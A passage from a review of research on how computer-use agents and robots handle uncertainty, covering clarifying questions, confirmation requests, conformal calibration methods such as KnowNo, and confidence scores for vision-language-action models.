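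In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clarifying the instructions before the agent started raised the success rate from 57.6% to 68.1% for an agent based on GPT-5 and from 70.2% to 73.1% for one based on Claude. In another condition, agents that failed could try again. The GPT-5 agent succeeded in 64.5% of cases when it was told only that it had failed, and in 73.0% when a simulated user also explained what had gone wrong.

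That explanation could in principle correct a misreading, because the simulated user had a record of the agent's actions. But the simulated user also had information from the program that scored the task. A real user would first have to notice the mistake, and by then it might be too late to undo it.

### Wrong answers and tired users

Many of these experiments assume that the user answers correctly. The recorded tests of OS-Kairos supply the right action, and VeriOS uses answers written in advance. In EgoUseBench, where some tasks have several plausible targets, the agent's first question gets the same helpful reply however it is worded. Agents can also pass these tasks by guessing, so a high score on them is not evidence that asking helped.

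The live test of OS-Kairos is partial evidence against this objection, since a person provided the help and success still rose to 70%. But the test covered only 50 tasks, and cooperative help made the conditions favourable. People who delegate a task may not be watching the screen or know what the agent has done so far.

Asking can hurt when the user's answer is wrong. In the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the forced question also reduced the number of successes on 36 web tasks with complete instructions from 21 to 17. The simulated user sometimes added conditions that were not in the original task. In another case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every run failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

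Real people differ from simulated ones in other ways. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in a test of service agents with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

The rule for handing over a click also covers a user who makes mistakes. If a wrong payment is 50 times as bad as a question, and the user answers correctly 95% of the time, the agent should ask only when its own confidence is below 0.95 − 1/50, or 93%. If constant interruptions make the user careless and only 80% of the answers are right, the limit falls to 78%. A needless question therefore interrupts the user and may also make the next answer less reliable. None of the agent studies above measured whether people answer the tenth question as carefully as the first.

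The way an agent expresses doubt may also affect how people respond. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played a word-guessing game with advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty. This suggests that an agent could lose its user's trust by hedging at every step, even when its doubts are justified. However, a word game has no screen to check, and its players expect to take part in every turn, unlike someone who has handed over a task.

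### When a confident misreading triggers no question

An agent that asks only when it is in doubt will not ask about a misreading it is sure of. In the recorded tests of OS-Kairos, every request for help got the correct action, so all the remaining errors happened at steps where the agent's score was high enough to act. These errors made up 4% of steps on the researchers' own tasks and 12% on AITZ, another set of phone tasks. One such error is enough to fail a task, and the agent completed only 24.5% of the AITZ tasks despite perfect help. Raising the score required to act without asking would catch some of these errors but interrupt the user more often. The error figures also include mistakes in reasoning and typing, so they don't measure the rate of confident misreadings.

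Developers can require an agent to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as payments and deletions, whether or not it is uncertain. Users can also request this themselves. On web tasks that changed something, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the result first, and in 16% of runs where the user told the agent to act.

Asking the user to confirm an action catches a misreading only if the user can compare the agent's account with the facts. Li, Cao and colleagues had simulated users judge 800 failed runs of action tasks. The users considered 56% of the tasks done based on the agent's final message and the open browser tabs, but 27% after seeing what had actually changed on the website. Some of these runs counted as failures only because the agent had stopped at the user's request, and real people may judge differently.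 Still, a confirmation request should include an enlarged view of the price or button along with the agent's description, because a misreading will make the description wrong too.

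## How do robots act on doubt about what they see?

A robot can move its camera to see behind an obstacle, while zooming in gives a screen agent more detail only about what is already on the screen. A robot's mistakes, such as breaking a glass, are often harder to undo. Many robots also output continuous movements instead of words or digits, so they may have no answer token whose probability could serve as a confidence score.

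### Asking when several plans remain plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model plans the robot's next step from a text description of the scene:

1. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
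3. The program keeps every option above a threshold that conformal prediction has set from 400 labelled examples.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses.

For example, a user may ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the user meant.

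KnowNo also deals with errors that add up over a long task. Ren and colleagues score each sequence of steps by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, and calibrate on whole sequences. A target of 75% then applies to the whole task instead of to each step.

In 50 trials with that target, a robot arm that sorted toy food completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

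The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. If an object detector labels a metal bowl as plastic and there is no other bowl, the planner has only one plausible option, so nothing prompts the robot to ask for help.

### Separating doubt about the scene from doubt about the plan

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) include the image when calculating uncertainty. They separate perception uncertainty, which is doubt about the objects in view, from decision uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a plan obeys the task's rules. In their tests, the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B generates a driving plan from an image of a street scene.

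To calibrate the perception score, the researchers ran a classifier on about 3,000 objects in 542 simulated images and recorded its confidence in each object's true label. For a new object, they take the classifier's confidence in its second choice. The score is the share of calibration objects whose true label received more confidence than this second choice. If the second choice has a confidence of 0.10, and 95% of the calibration objects had a confidence above 0.10 in their true label, the score is 0.95.

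Conformal prediction supports a lower bound on the chance of a correct reading only if the threshold is chosen before the new image arrives. Bhatt and colleagues describe the score as such a bound, but its threshold depends on the new image. Suppose the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.50 and "billboard" 0.49. If it gave the true label more than 0.49 for 90% of the calibration objects, the score is 0.90, even though the classifier rates the two labels almost equally likely.

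When the score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly and takes a new picture. It repeats this until the score reaches 0.7. On 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936. Some of that rise was inevitable because the robot keeps looking until the score is high enough. Comparing its labels with the true objects before and after it looked again would show whether it also made fewer mistakes.

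Most of the improvement in the plans came from training. With the better images, the original model's plans had an average 31.6% probability of satisfying all ten traffic rules. Fine-tuning on plans that obeyed the rules raised this to 95.9%. Leaving uncertain images in the training data resulted in 93.3%, so filtering them out added 2.6 points.

The fine-tuned model still broke a rule in 4 of the 50 scenes. All four plans had a decision score below 0.7, so a robot that declined plans below that threshold would have avoided every violation. The threshold would be less useful if it also stopped many sound plans.

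### Choosing where to look

Bhatt and colleagues' robot has a rule for when to look again, but turning the camera may show only more of the same obstacle. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes a robot that was pushing clutter away from a target. Its arm blocked one camera and an object blocked the camera on its wrist, so neither image showed clearly whether it should stop. A second picture from either position would have had the same problem.

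The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that a robot first has to work out what its current view lacks and which movement would reveal it. As with zooming, the expected benefit must outweigh the drawbacks, which for a robot include the risk of knocking something over.

Several newer systems learn where to point the camera:

- *Look Before You Act* (2026) describes a module that takes a colour image, a depth image and the instruction, and predicts a path of 30 camera positions. The training data were 20,000 simulated examples and 1,200 physical ones. The module does not guarantee that the path is free of collisions.
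- *I-Perceive* (2026) predicts a single camera position that suits the instruction, and can revise it after each new view.
- *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) learns from first-person recordings of people. The robot moves to find a hidden target, and what it sees determines what it does next.

The first two choose a view based on the scene and the instruction, without a calibrated measure of doubt. A robot could use a confidence score to decide whether to look and the learned module to decide where.

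### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend KnowNo to robots that may be unable to carry out a good plan. Their system checks possible movements before the robot makes one:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten movement sequences from the current camera images.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future images, generates the likely result of each sequence.
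3. Gemini 3 Flash describes each predicted result in words, such as the cup ending up in the left bin. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimates how well each description fits the instruction. It also rates the option "none of the above".

A conformal threshold then determines which options remain. If a single movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on the correction.

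The VLM was too confident when asked directly, so the researchers have it list what the user might want and estimate the probability of each possibility before answering. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. The model has to consider that the user may be left-handed, which makes "none of the above" more likely.

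Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, with a target of 85%. The table shows results for a real robot arm placing a cup in one of two bins, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction.

| Version | Success, clear instruction | Success, ambiguous instruction | Failed without requesting help, ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 65% |
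| Uncalibrated VLM picks the movement | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated VLM, can ask questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| Same, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration and questions helped most when the instruction was ambiguous. Training on corrections raised success further, but the robot then stopped asking for help, even though the researchers had recalibrated the VLM. Its failures on ambiguous instructions rose from two to four. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are a reason to check a robot's help requests again after retraining.

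The system also needed less physical help than competing methods. People corrected the robot during about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 16% for a method that asks for help whenever several copies of the policy disagree.

A misreading can still get past these checks. The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts the right outcome and that the description of that outcome is correct and complete. If Gemini reads the tag on the "dirty" bin as "clean", all the later probabilities are based on a false description. The robot also has no option to look again, although a closer view of the tag would take less effort than asking a question.

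### Confidence from motor commands

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Some, such as OpenVLA, output each command as seven tokens, one for each dimension of movement. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and tested whether the average matched the robot's chance of completing the whole task.

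This is a lot to infer from tokens that describe only the next small movement. Averaging can also hide doubt about a single token, as it can with click coordinates.

The researchers tested four token-based models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 500 trials per group of tasks. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error (ECE) on tasks where they succeeded more often. The trend was less clear for UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens encode movements less directly.

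One of the two corrections Zollo and Zemel propose is a prompt ensemble. A language model rewords the instruction 20 times and the program averages the resulting confidences, while the robot still follows the original wording. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The improvement comes from removing sensitivity to wording, so it doesn't show that the robot detects doubt about the image any better.

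The other correction rescales each dimension separately. A gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while a large wrist rotation may be rare. ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and fitting a separate curve to each dimension reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with the best single correction.

Confidence was most informative near the middle of a task. In six combinations of model and task group, calibration improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a robot can have high confidence in its next movement even after the task has become impossible.

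In one trial, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and it later knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence was low and its gripper was near an object could have prevented this. In another trial, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have stopped some successful runs, and it requires an estimate of progress, which the researchers calculated only after each run ended.

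### Confidence without token probabilities

Many newer VLAs, including π0.5, generate smooth movements by gradually transforming random noise, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's hidden states and the position of the robot's body to measure how similar the current situation is to those in successful demonstrations.

It does this by training a small network on random labels. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a random list of 64 values, each either +1 or −1. The network can learn the list exactly for a situation that occurs once, but if similar situations occur many times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared value of the prediction is about 1/*n* for a situation that occurs *n* times, or 1 for a single occurrence and 0.01 for a hundred.

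The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may indicate a failure after one. The researchers then use labelled successes and failures to convert the score into a probability.

On simulated tasks with π0.5, VLAConf separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a simple classifier on the same model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues measured this halfway through each run, but for successful runs they defined "halfway" by the moment of success, which nobody knows in advance. Failed runs have no such moment, so their halfway point probably comes later. Because the method keeps the highest risk score so far, the extra steps alone can raise a failed run's score.

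Scores from before the robot's first movement avoid this problem, but they were much less informative. Their average Brier score for π0.5 was 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 that would have come from always predicting the success rate for each group of tasks.

The researchers also let an expert policy take over briefly when VLAConf indicated a high risk of failure. Handovers in 10% of 300 simulated runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when the program chose 9% of the runs at random. Handovers in 30% of the runs raised it less, to 92.0%. The program chose the high-risk runs by comparing complete recordings, which a working robot could not do.

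### Training a policy to be less confident when it fails

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) changes the policy itself, OpenVLA, through training. The training data are pairs of moments, one from a successful run of a task and one from a failed run, taken at about the same fraction of each run. OpenVLA's average token probability should be at least 0.2 higher in the successful run, and training penalises the square of any shortfall. For example, if the probability is 0.70 in the successful run and 0.65 in the failed one, the gap is only 0.05, so the shortfall is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.0225.

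Godwin measured results at fixed steps, which avoids the timing problem in VLAConf. Before training, using the least certain of the seven tokens to predict failures was slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45. After training, the same measure reached 0.73.

Training may have reduced the robot's skill. The original policy completed 58 of 100 test tasks, and three trained versions completed 58, 54 and 53. A linear probe on the original model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The trained policy's average token probability reached an AUROC of 0.74, but the 95% interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.20, so it may be no better than the probe. A developer who can read hidden states therefore has good reason to try the probe first.

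### From simulation to real robots

Zollo and Zemel's results and Godwin's all come from simulation, where a program can reset the scene hundreds of times. Huang and colleagues also ran VLAConf on a real robot arm. The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores with the score from always using each task's observed success rate as the confidence.

| Task | Successful runs | VLAConf | Constant success rate |
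|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did slightly worse than the constant on all three tasks. The comparison favours the constant, which uses a success rate known only afterwards. Even so, the real runs provide no evidence that the score distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

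Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, had better results on a real arm in a toy kitchen. In 160 runs, they marked every step at which the robot's action did not advance its task. They then trained a small network to predict these labels from the uncertainty of each token in a command. It flagged 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its flags were correct.

The network's performance depended heavily on its training labels. A network trained only on whether each run succeeded flagged 19% of the steps that needed help. Detailed labels require an expert to judge every step, and the network trained on them also triggered requests for help in some runs that were going well. Both networks performed worse when the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones.

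### Does predicted failure mean a recognised misreading?

The scores for VLAs predict whether the robot will fail or need help, whatever the cause. A robot can see a cup correctly and still drop it, so a good result does not show that the scores detect errors in what the robot sees.

Misreadings may be a small share of failures. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes 9% of 180 failures to errors in locating objects or judging depth. If that share is typical, a score that detects misreadings no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) but has an AUROC of 0.91 on all other failures would still reach 0.87 overall and look like a good detector.

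The share of failures that come from misunderstanding the scene or task varies with the robot and the task. In one test in *APT* (2026), all 20 of π0.5's failures involved the wrong task or the wrong object. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 had the lowest rate of failures in understanding the scene or task, but it still often had an unstable grasp or repeated the same movement.

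Even when a robot picks the wrong object, it may not have misread the scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* reports that π0.5 twice took an eggplant for a grape, which was probably a misreading. But in *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found robots that reached for the wrong object out of habit. The researchers kept each scene the same and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the requested one in 10.8%.

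Simple probes could still identify the requested object from the policy's hidden states, so the policy had encoded the new instruction. But the instruction rarely controlled the movement. A score based on familiarity could be high here, because the robot is making a familiar movement in a familiar scene.

Errors after a failed grasp are just as hard to interpret. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed a bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate anyway. The robot may have misread the new image, or it may have continued a practised movement without using the image.

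### An experiment that could separate them

In simulation, researchers can test directly whether a robot failed because it misread the scene or because of its movement. They would restart the failed run from exactly the same state and give the policy the target's true identity and position, much as a tester can give a screen agent the true contents of a page. Success on the second attempt would suggest a misreading, while another failure would suggest a problem with the movement. Such a test is feasible, since *LIBERO-RECOVER* cites earlier work in which supplying target positions improved a policy's performance.

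Some robots would succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the researchers would also need to repeat each run without the extra information. They could then calculate AUROC separately for failures caused by misreading and failures caused by poor movement, using only confidence scores from before the gripper touches anything.

A second test would change the view and the difficulty of the grasp independently. On a real robot, researchers could partly cover the label on a cup, or replace the cup with a more slippery one that looks identical. If the confidence score reflects doubt about the image, covering the label should lower it, but the slippery cup should not change it before contact. The score should recover if the robot moves its camera and can read the whole label. The cup named in the instruction should change from trial to trial, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests, so that the robot cannot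 succeed by always picking the same one.
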